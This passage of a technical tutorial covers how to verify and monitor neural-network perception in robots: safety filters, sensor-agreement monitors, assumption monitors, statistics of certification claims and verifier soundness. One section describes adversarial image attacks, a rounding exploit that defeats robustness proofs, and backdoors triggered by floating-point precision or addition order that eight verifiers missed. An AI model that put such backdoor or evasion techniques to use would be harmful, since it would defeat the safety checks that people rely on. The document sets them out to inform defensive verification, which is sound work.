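The extra filters worked less well when the car was attacked on a curve, because the motion model assumes constant velocity and predicts a straight path. Each frame covers about 35 km², so a pixel is roughly 0.54 m wide. After three missed frames, a car driving at 10 m/s around a bend with a radius of 50 m is 5.7 m (about 11 px) from the straight-line prediction, which is more than a car's length. The neighbours' filters make the same kind of error on the same bend, so the program may assign several detections wrongly.

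### Changing the control instead of the estimate

GUARDIAN, the safety filter from Rober and colleagues, leaves the perception network as it is and changes the robot's control when the estimate is too uncertain. At each step, it works as follows:

1. The camera delivers an image that an attacker may have changed by up to $\epsilon$ per pixel. The clean image must therefore lie within $\epsilon$ of it.
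2. A network verifier bounds the estimates for all images in this range.
3. The program widens the bounds by a calibrated error term, which limits how far the network's estimate can be from the truth on a clean image. The resulting box $\bar{\mathcal{X}}_t$ contains the true state.
4. The safety filter checks the planned control $u$ against every state in the box and every allowed physical disturbance $d$.

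The check uses a Hamilton-Jacobi value function $V$, computed in advance. Here $V(s) \ge 0$ means that some control strategy can keep the robot safe from state $s$. The filter computes

$$\Phi(\bar{\mathcal{X}}_t, u) = \min_{s \in \bar{\mathcal{X}}_t,\; d} V(f(s,u,d))$$

and keeps the planned control if the result is at least 0. Otherwise, it applies the control with the largest $\Phi$.

Suppose the network estimates that a taxiing aircraft is 8 m from the centre line, the verifier's bounds are 7.4 and 8.9 m, and the error term is 0.5 m. The filter must account for every position from 6.9 to 9.4 m. If the planned steering is safe at 8 m but not at 9.4 m, the filter overrides it.

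Rober and colleagues prove that a robot that starts in the safe region stays there, provided that the error term is valid and two assumptions hold:

- Near the boundary of the safe region, $V$ is smooth, and for any convex set of states there, some direction of control doesn't reduce $V$ for any of them. The engineer can check this before the robot operates.
- The box is small enough. When the filter intervenes, every state in the box must be either close to the boundary or safe for one more step under any control, and a single convex set near the boundary must contain all the states that aren't safe in this way. This depends on the image, so the robot has to check it while operating.

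A box that stretches across the whole runway breaks the second assumption. An aircraft near the left edge would have to steer right and one near the right edge would have to steer left, so no single direction helps both.

In the taxiing test, which used images of 8 by 16 pixels and $\epsilon = 0.021$, an attack drove the aircraft off the runway without GUARDIAN, but the aircraft stayed on the runway with it. For about 3 m, the box extended beyond the runway's edge, so no control could make $\Phi$ positive. The filter steered fully to the right, which was still the safe direction for every possible position.

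Rober and colleagues also simulated 100,000 runs, all of which stayed on the runway. These were variations of one attacked run, with different true aircraft positions and physical disturbances, so they do not represent 100,000 different attacks. The filter took 0.032 s per step on a desktop processor, about a third of the 0.1 s available, and would take longer with larger images and networks. The grid for $V$ again limits the number of state variables, and the proof covers only one control input.

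An experiment compared GUARDIAN with three filters based on control barrier functions, which limit how fast a system may approach the boundary of its safe set. The test system has one state variable, which must stay between −1 and 1. Its sensor is much less reliable near the lower limit, where noise of 0.1 can shift the estimate by about 0.39, compared with about 0.02 near the upper limit.

One of the other filters assumed the largest error everywhere, so it was as cautious at the upper limit as at the lower one. An adaptive version was less cautious but crossed the lower limit. The remaining filter used the same state bounds as GUARDIAN and kept the system safe, but further from the limits than GUARDIAN did. When the noise doubled to 0.2, its optimisation failed, while GUARDIAN still kept the system safe. Rober and colleagues point out that the other filters were not designed to withstand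 adversarial attacks. The comparison also uses a system much simpler than a camera-based robot.

### Comparing redundant outputs

GUARDIAN needs a known limit on the disturbance, but a robot with several sensors can detect some faults without one by checking whether the sensors agree. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) applied this idea in a simulator to Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software.

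Antonante and colleagues' monitor compares the obstacles reported by the camera, lidar, radar and fusion software. It tests whether each of the six pairs of outputs agrees on the number of obstacles, their positions (to within 2.5 m) and their classes, which gives 18 tests. If a test fails, at least one of the two outputs is wrong, but the test doesn't show which. To identify the faulty output, they combine the test results in a probabilistic model.

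Detecting a fault was easier than identifying it. Most methods detected faults with a precision above 90% and a recall above 80%. On single time steps, raising an alarm whenever any test failed was correct for 89% of 165 test samples, and no method did better. The probabilistic model was the most accurate at identifying faults, but its recall was only 67%. It took less than 4 ms per check.

In a separate scenario, a deer crossed the road and the camera failed to detect it. Over ten runs in different light and weather, the alarm came 7.5 s before the collision on average, and the car needed about 1 s to stop. There were no false alarms, although ten runs are too few to rule out a rate as high as one run in four. For a few metres, though, the deer was outside the radar's field of view, and the alarm stopped because the camera and the lidar both missed the deer and therefore agreed.

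A single camera can provide redundancy too, if it detects more keypoints than the pose calculation needs. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) adapts a method that aircraft use to check satellite navigation. In one example, the network placed the far end of a runway 184 m too close. No plausible aircraft pose fits both the misplaced keypoints and the correct ones, so the best fit has large reprojection errors and the monitor raises an alarm.

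Errors that agree with each other pass this test, as with the uniformly shifted keypoints on the flat sign. *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (2026) therefore also computes a protection level, a bound on the pose error that may remain after the test passes. *Visual Measurement Integrity Monitoring for UAV Localization* (2019) describes protection levels as the largest errors that the fault detector is not expected to detect. A planner can compare this level with the error it can tolerate, even without an alarm.

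### Monitoring the assumptions of a proof

A monitor can also check whether a proof still applies. The filter analysis ruled out a switch to another car by assuming that neighbouring cars are at least 20 px away and that disturbances move detections by at most 2 px. The tracker can measure the gaps between detections, but it has to infer the disturbance from other evidence.

*Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) estimates the probability that each verification assumption holds. The method was tested in simulation on a car climbing a hill and an underwater vehicle following a pipeline. For each system, one monitor estimates whether the state or starting conditions lie in the verified region, and another tests whether recent observations fit the motion and sensor models. Multiplying the two probabilities gives a combined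 confidence, so 0.9 and 0.8 would give 0.72.

When moments from which the underwater vehicle stayed safe were randomly paired with moments from which it did not, the combined confidence was higher for the safe moment in 82% of pairs. For the car, the figure was 78%. Both were better than either monitor alone. The systems used neural network controllers but no camera, so the results provide little evidence about how well such monitors would work on images.

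A broken assumption doesn't always lead to a failure. The car still succeeded in 18% of cases where the assumptions were broken, and the underwater vehicle stayed safe in 6%. Even a perfect monitor of these assumptions would therefore raise some unnecessary alarms.

Missed alarms are usually worse than false alarms, so Ruchkin and colleagues also calibrated the monitors with a heavier penalty for overconfidence. For the underwater vehicle, this removed the combined monitor's measured overconfidence but raised its average calibration error from 0.11 to 0.31, while for the car, overconfidence barely changed.

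### What to do after an alarm

The right response depends on what the robot can do safely without the suspect estimate. A slow ground robot can stop, whereas a landing aircraft may be able to abandon the approach and climb. A tracker can mark its estimate as unreliable and keep predicting while it searches for the target, and the planner can leave more room in the meantime. Ruchkin and colleagues list a backup controller, a recovery manoeuvre and human help as options. The backup shouldn't depend on the faulty sensor, and a human needs enough time to understand the situation.

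*RoboMonitor* (2026) reports results for both detection and recovery, although it monitors a robot's tasks, not its state estimates. On a real packing robot, it detected 15 of 18 failures, and 13 of the 15 recovery attempts succeeded, so the robot recovered from 72% of its failures. None of the 40 trials had a false recovery trigger.

A run-time monitor can detect failures well and still make a robot perform worse. *RESCUE* (2026) examined 1,562 runs of robots whose controllers turn images and instructions into actions, and simulated what would have happened with and without an intervention. Some monitors that scored well on detection and timing did more harm than good once the evaluation included false alarms and the drawbacks of intervening.

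Frequent checks make this problem worse. A monitor that runs every 0.3 s, like the one on Apollo, makes 12,000 checks per hour. If 0.1% of them gave false alarms, the car would get 12 per hour, and stopping each time could itself cause accidents. Raising the alarm threshold reduces false alarms but misses more failures. Engineers also need independent labels to count false alarms correctly. As *Physical AI* (2026) points out, an alarm isn't false just because the intervention prevented the failure.

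The engineer should then verify the system again with the monitor and the response included, starting with how long both take. In the deer scenario, the car drove at about 6.2 m/s, so it could travel 1.8 m between two checks and another 3.2 m while braking at 6 m/s². The fault therefore has to be detectable at least 5 m before the obstacle, plus the distance the car covers while the software processes the alarm.

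## Judging a verification claim: what the proof leaves out

A supplier who calls an estimator "verified" usually has a proof that for every input in a set $\mathcal{D}_{\text{in}}$, the output lies in a set $\mathcal{D}_{\text{out}}$. Anyone judging the claim needs to know how far the proof applies to the robot. It may cover the wrong images, rest on an assumption that fails outdoors, or apply to a network that differs slightly from the one on the robot's computer. The verifier may also have a bug.

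### No formula for "a runway"

For a network that locates a runway, $\mathcal{D}_{\text{out}}$ is easy to define, for example as all positions within 3 px of the runway's true corner. $\mathcal{D}_{\text{in}}$ should contain every image that shows a runway, but nobody has a formula for that set. A rule such as "two long bright edges that converge towards the horizon" would include a straight road and exclude a runway in fog. A verifier needs an accurate rule, but engineers train the network on examples because they can't write one.

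A verifier can start from a photograph that a person has labelled and let only the disturbance vary. The proof then covers only that photograph and its disturbed versions, and it depends on the label being correct. If the annotator marked the wrong car, the proof shows that the tracker reliably detects that car instead of the intended one. The alternative is to use a geometric or learned model of the camera, but a proof for a runway marked "30" doesn't apply to one marked "12".

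The wording of a claim usually shows what the proof leaves out. A claim can be literally true if it names the photographs and disturbances, or the target and the pose region, but "verified on runway images" can't be. If the operator controls the environment, the best remedy is to change it. For example, a warehouse can put a marker of known shape on every loading dock, which gives the engineer a formula for how the marker should appear in the camera image.

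### From 95 certified images to 95% of operation

Suppose a supplier certifies 95 of 100 test images and concludes that the estimator is safe 95% of the time. Even if the images are a random sample of what the robot sees, the 95% confidence interval for the true share of certifiable images is about 89% to 98%.

The sample is also rarely random. If all 100 images show daylight, but the robot works at dusk for a fifth of its time and the verifier could certify only 40% of dusk images, the certified share over the whole operation is $0.8 \times 95\% + 0.2 \times 40\% = 84\%$.

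The share of images on which an estimator fails also doesn't determine the share of flights affected. Suppose the estimator fails on 5% of the frames in 100 flights of 1,000 frames each. The 5,000 bad frames could all come from five flights in heavy rain, leaving the other 95 free of errors, or they could be spread evenly, with 50 in every flight. A filter may tolerate 50 scattered errors but not 50 in a row, so the engineer needs to know how the failures cluster.

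Finally, the frames from the next flight will probably lie outside all the certified sets, and an uncertified image may still be safe. The 95% is therefore a test result, subject to the usual rules for test samples, even though each test is a proof.

To narrow this gap, the supplier can draw images from operating logs, report each lighting and weather condition separately, and count whole flights. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, recommend reporting such results in a form that separates two kinds of chance:

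$$\Pr_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\,\Pr_{\Omega}[\text{guarantee holds}] \ge 1-\alpha\,\big] \ge 1-\delta$$

The inner probability is over flights in operation, and the outer one is over the random sample of test flights. For $\alpha = \delta = 0.05$, an engineer needs 59 independent test flights without a violation, since $0.95^{59} \approx 0.048$. If one flight violates the guarantee, the engineer needs 93 in total. The result holds only for flights under the same conditions as the tests.

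### Assumptions that nobody wrote down

Li and colleagues describe an assumption as the link between a proof about a model and a fact about a machine. In simplified notation,

$$(\text{model satisfies } \hat{G}) \;\wedge\; A \;\Rightarrow\; (\text{robot satisfies } G)$$

If the assumption $A$ is false, the proof about the model is still correct, but it no longer supports any conclusion about the robot.

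Li and colleagues reviewed 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 on cyber-physical systems, in which computers control physical machines, to find out what researchers assume. They extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees and sorted the assumptions into four categories. An assumption can carry several labels, so the shares in the table are out of 637 labels. The examples in the last column apply the categories to the aerial vehicle tracker.

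| Category | Share | What it contains | Example for a vehicle tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modelling | 53.8% | How the model simplifies the system, where it is valid, properties of neural networks | Cars drive at nearly constant velocity |
| External constraints | 19.0% | Surroundings, people, faults and attacks, fixed tools such as simulators | Neighbouring cars stay at least 20 px away |
| Physical | 18.7% | Real dynamics, actuator limits, starting states, timing | The track starts on the right car |
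| Interface and estimation | 8.5% | Sensing and perception | No more than two successive detections go missing |

The smallest category contains the assumptions that matter most for a learned estimator. Perception assumptions were especially rare for safety guarantees, and authors seldom stated any property of the neural network itself. Many safety and robustness guarantees also applied only to certain starting states, so a tracker would have to be initialised correctly for such a guarantee to hold.

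These figures cover only what authors write down, and they may exaggerate the gap. Li and colleagues assigned the labels by hand and warn that they may have put some sensing and perception assumptions under the broad label for model abstraction. Their search also favoured papers on modelling and verification, and authors may have left out other assumptions because of page limits. Even so, if a claim doesn't mention missed detections, delays or sensor noise, the supplier has probably assumed that they don't occur.

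A useful assumption is one that a program can check. Li and colleagues give the example of a safety proof that assumes at most $k$ measurements are missing in every window of $m$. An engineer could make this assumption for the tracker with $k = 2$ and $m = 10$, search old recordings for violations, and run the same check during operation. Repeating the proof with $k = 3$ would show how much the guarantee weakens when one more measurement can be missing.

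Assumptions can also be too strict. Ruchkin and colleagues point out that if a proof requires zero measurement noise, a monitor of that assumption would raise an alarm almost constantly. They suggest finding workable assumptions by dividing the starting states and model parameters into boxes and verifying each box separately. The boxes that pass form the assumption.

### Why "unknown" is common

Verification takes longer for larger inputs and deeper networks. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) explains that the exact problem is NP-complete for the most popular kinds of network and property, and that the worst-case effort depends on the number of nonlinear units. The paper puts the practical limit at a few million neurons.

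Input size matters because the verifier can't examine every combination of input ranges. Splitting each input's range in half gives 32 cases for 5 inputs, but for the 8,112 inputs of the small YOLO benchmark, the number of cases would have more than 2,400 digits. Depth matters because each layer starts from the loose bounds of the one before. If every layer made the bounds 20% too wide, they would be about 6 times too wide after 10 layers and about 1,200 times too wide after 39, the depth of the keypoint network in the parked-aircraft tests.

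Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, provide good evidence that the resulting "unknown" reveals little. They trained 26 small networks to misclassify chosen points within the permitted disturbance while classifying other disturbed inputs correctly. They kept only the points that strong attacks failed to find, which left 206 instances with a known counterexample. They also included ordinary instances without a planted counterexample.

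PyRAT returned neither a proof nor a counterexample within the 100-second limit for any of the 186 hidden-counterexample instances it could process, although all of these properties were false. On the simplest convolutional networks, it also proved only 25% of the ordinary instances, even though the attacks had found no failure in any of them. PyRAT therefore returned "unknown" both for properties that were certainly false and for others that were probably true.

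If a supplier reports the proofs and adds that "no violations were found", readers can't tell how many cases the verifier left unresolved. The supplier should give separate counts for proved, refuted and unresolved cases. More computing time, smaller image crops or a network trained for easier verification may resolve some of the unresolved cases. The robot needs a fallback for the conditions represented by the rest, just as it would for a known failure.

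### The arithmetic on the robot

Most verifiers analyse a network as if it computed with exact real numbers. The robot's computer rounds after almost every operation, so the order of operations can change the result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, for example, evaluating $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$ from left to right gives 0, because the format can't represent $2^{24} + 1$. In 64-bit arithmetic the result is 1.

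Rounding can also break a property that holds in theory. The SoftSign function, $x/(|x|+1)$, never decreases as $x$ grows, but Manino and colleagues show that in 32-bit arithmetic, raising $x$ from 15 to about 15.000003 lowers the output from 0.9375 to about 0.93749994.

Such errors are harmless in a detection that may be off by 3 px, but they become dangerous where the estimator makes an all-or-nothing choice, such as between two heatmap pixels with almost equal values. The gate and the association step make similar choices.

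In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) showed that rounding can defeat a robustness proof for an ordinary trained network. They adjusted the brightness of an image until the verifier, MIPVerify, could only just prove robustness. They then took the disturbed image closest to failure and added random changes of up to 0.0000002 per pixel, staying within the permitted range. They tested 64 images with five ways of computing the same network and found a misclassified image in 82 of the 320 cases. The fastest method, which also rounds the most, failed in 32 of its 64 cases.

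Jia and Rinard's 82 failures in 320 show that a proof with almost no margin can't be trusted. They chose the brightness to make failure likely, so this isn't the failure rate of verified networks in general. Proving robustness for $\epsilon = 0.1$ and claiming it only for 0.09999 adds a margin, but they warn that nothing guarantees it is large enough. The engineer needs a proven bound on the rounding error of the deployed software.

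An attacker who supplies the network can do much more. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, added a neuron that computes the sum from the 32-bit example and triggers a backdoor when the result is 0. Their digit classifier correctly classified 98.11% of test images in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit. In other versions, the backdoor depended on the order of additions. The accuracy of one version rose from 0.11% to 98.11% on the same graphics processor when the batch size, the number of images processed together, changed from 1 to 10.

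Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers in ten configurations. All of them missed the precision backdoor and the hardest of the three order-dependent backdoors, although none of the tested computing environments triggered the latter. A network from a trusted developer is unlikely to contain such a backdoor, so these results matter most to a buyer who relies on a verifier to vet a network from outside.

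If a supplier says the verifier accounts for rounding, this usually means, according to Szász and colleagues, that its bounds hold for the network computed in exact arithmetic, despite the verifier's own rounding. Those bounds do not cover the robot's rounding. They expect a proof to hold for the robot if the robot always performs the operations in the same order and the verifier uses the robot's order, precision and rounding rule.

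Quantisation, which restricts numbers to a coarse grid, can make a proof more reliable or make it inapplicable. Suppose all activations and weights are multiples of 0.1, so every exact sum of their products is a multiple of 0.01. If the computing error is at most 0.004, a computed result of 0.5237 must have an exact value of 0.52, and rounding to the nearest multiple of 0.01 removes the error. Jia and Rinard propose this so that the verifier and the robot compute the same results. But if a supplier verifies the original network and quantises it afterwards to save memory, the robot runs a different network. The engineer then has to verify the new network or prove a limit on how far its outputs can differ from the original's.

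Verifying the program itself would avoid the mismatch, but current tools aren't ready. Manino and colleagues ran eight software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code with known answers. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11% and a wrong one on 3%, so about a fifth of their verdicts were wrong. The tools couldn't reliably check more than one layer.

### Bugs in the verifier

The hidden counterexamples caught false proofs from three tools, as intended. α,β-CROWN and another leading tool, NeuralSAT, each reported proofs for 10 of the 206 false properties in one of their settings. The 2023 version of Marabou reported proofs for 29.

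The errors in the first two tools came from the same library, which both used to compute bounds. The library mishandled average pooling, a layer that replaces each small window of values with its mean. If the window moved by anything other than its own width, the library returned wrong bounds without warning. The developers have since fixed the bug. A buyer who had used one tool to check the other could have received the same wrong answer twice, so a confirming tool should have independent code.

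False proofs are hardest to notice when no other tool has produced a result. Zhou and colleagues recall that in the 2023 competition, Marabou reported proofs for every instance of a vision-transformer benchmark on which nobody had found a counterexample. The result later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver. ACT's unconfirmed proofs in 2026 were on the same benchmark.

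The competition adopted hidden counterexamples in 2025. Kaulen and colleagues state that every instance in that benchmark has one, so any reported proof probably indicates a bug. This makes the benchmark easy to use but weakens it as a test, since a developer who knows the answers could tune a tool to them. The original version mixed in ordinary instances to prevent this. Only some verifiers produce a proof that a separate program can check, so that users don't have to trust the verifier itself.

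Rounding also causes disputes over counterexamples. The two-input network used earlier to compare verification methods has a maximum output of exactly 0.4, at $x_1 = 0.7$ and $x_2 = 0.3$, so the property $y \le 0.4$ is true. The upper limit of $x_1$ is also 0.7. If the judges allow inputs to exceed their limits by up to 0.0001, someone can submit $x_1 = 0.70005$, which gives $y = 0.4001$, and the judges would have to accept both the proof and the counterexample.

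Earlier competitions had such a tolerance, but Ladner and colleagues report that the 2026 rules require the submitted input to satisfy its limits exactly. The organisers run the network on that input in a fixed software environment. If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is valid and counts against any tool that reported a proof. If the output misses a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets full points, but the counterexample can't overturn another tool's proof.

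The rule makes verdicts reproducible, but the reference computation also rounds, so another computer could put an output at the boundary on the other side of the limit. A buyer should therefore rerun every counterexample on the robot's own computer and ask how much margin each proof leaves. For the two-input network, a proof of $y \le 0.45$ leaves a margin of 0.05, and a proof of $y \le 0.4$ leaves none.

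### What testing would miss

These gaps are reasons to read a proof carefully, but testing has most of them too. Test images can come from the wrong season, and results on a desktop computer can differ from those on the robot. A valid proof has the advantage of covering every point in the stated set.

Attacks, including one with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each, missed counterexamples that Zhou and colleagues had deliberately planted in neural networks. In two of the networks, the counterexamples lay on average only 0.0003 and 0.0007 from correctly classified inputs, while inputs ranged from about −1 to 1. A correct verifier can't certify a set that contains such a point, even if it fails to find the point. Because these counterexamples were planted, ordinary networks may have fewer of them.

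Verification also forces engineers to write down their assumptions. The tracker can pass a test without anyone noticing that neighbouring cars were never closer than 20 px. A proof that no switch can occur fails until the engineer enters that minimum distance as an assumption, which others can then question, measure and monitor.

### Standards

The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 (ISO/IEC, 2023) provides a methodology for selecting, applying and managing formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. The British standards body BSI lists it as current. The standard is about neural networks, so a supplier who follows it still has to make a separate case for the filter, the association step and the controller.

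Suppliers of aircraft systems may also cite work by EASA, the European aviation regulator, and Collins Aerospace on formal methods for learned estimators, or the joint SAE and EUROCAE document ARP6983 / ED-324. A buyer should ask which requirement in the cited document the proof is meant to satisfy, and then check whether it does.

### Ten questions for a claim

The table applies ten questions to a result from Luo and Liu's work on keypoints, in which their joint check certified 199 of 200 photographs with one object pasted beside a parked aircraft.

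| Question | Answer for this claim |
|---|---|
| What does the proof bound? | The joint error of 23 keypoints. The conversion from a pose tolerance to keypoint limits is approximate. |
| Does it compare the output with the truth? | Yes, with the true keypoints, so a network that is consistently wrong would fail. |
| Which inputs does it cover? | Blends of each photograph with one altered copy. Camera movement and blur are not included. |
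| Where do the images come from? | A random choice of 200 photographs of a parked aircraft. A buyer has to compare them with the robot's own surroundings. |
| How many cases did it prove, refute and leave open? | 199 proved, none refuted, 1 open. |
| Is the tolerance tight enough? | It allows 10° of rotation and up to 20 m of translation, too much for most robots that approach an aircraft. |
| Which parts of the robot are included? | The network and the choice of keypoints. A filter or controller would need its own analysis. |
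| Can the robot check the assumptions? | Not directly, since it has no undisturbed copy of the next image to compare with. |
| Does the proof match the robot's arithmetic? | Only if the robot's number format and order of operations match the analysis, or if someone bounds the difference. |
| Has anyone checked the verdict independently? | 100 sampled images per photograph revealed no failure. This would expose a gross error but doesn't replace a second verifier. |

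Given these answers, a buyer could accept the result as evidence that people and vehicles beside an aircraft rarely spoil a rough estimate of its pose, but not as proof that a robot can safely connect a fuel hose. The quickest way to settle the matter is to ask for the same check at the tolerance the robot needs, because the method certified only 5% of the photographs at the tightest tolerance tested.
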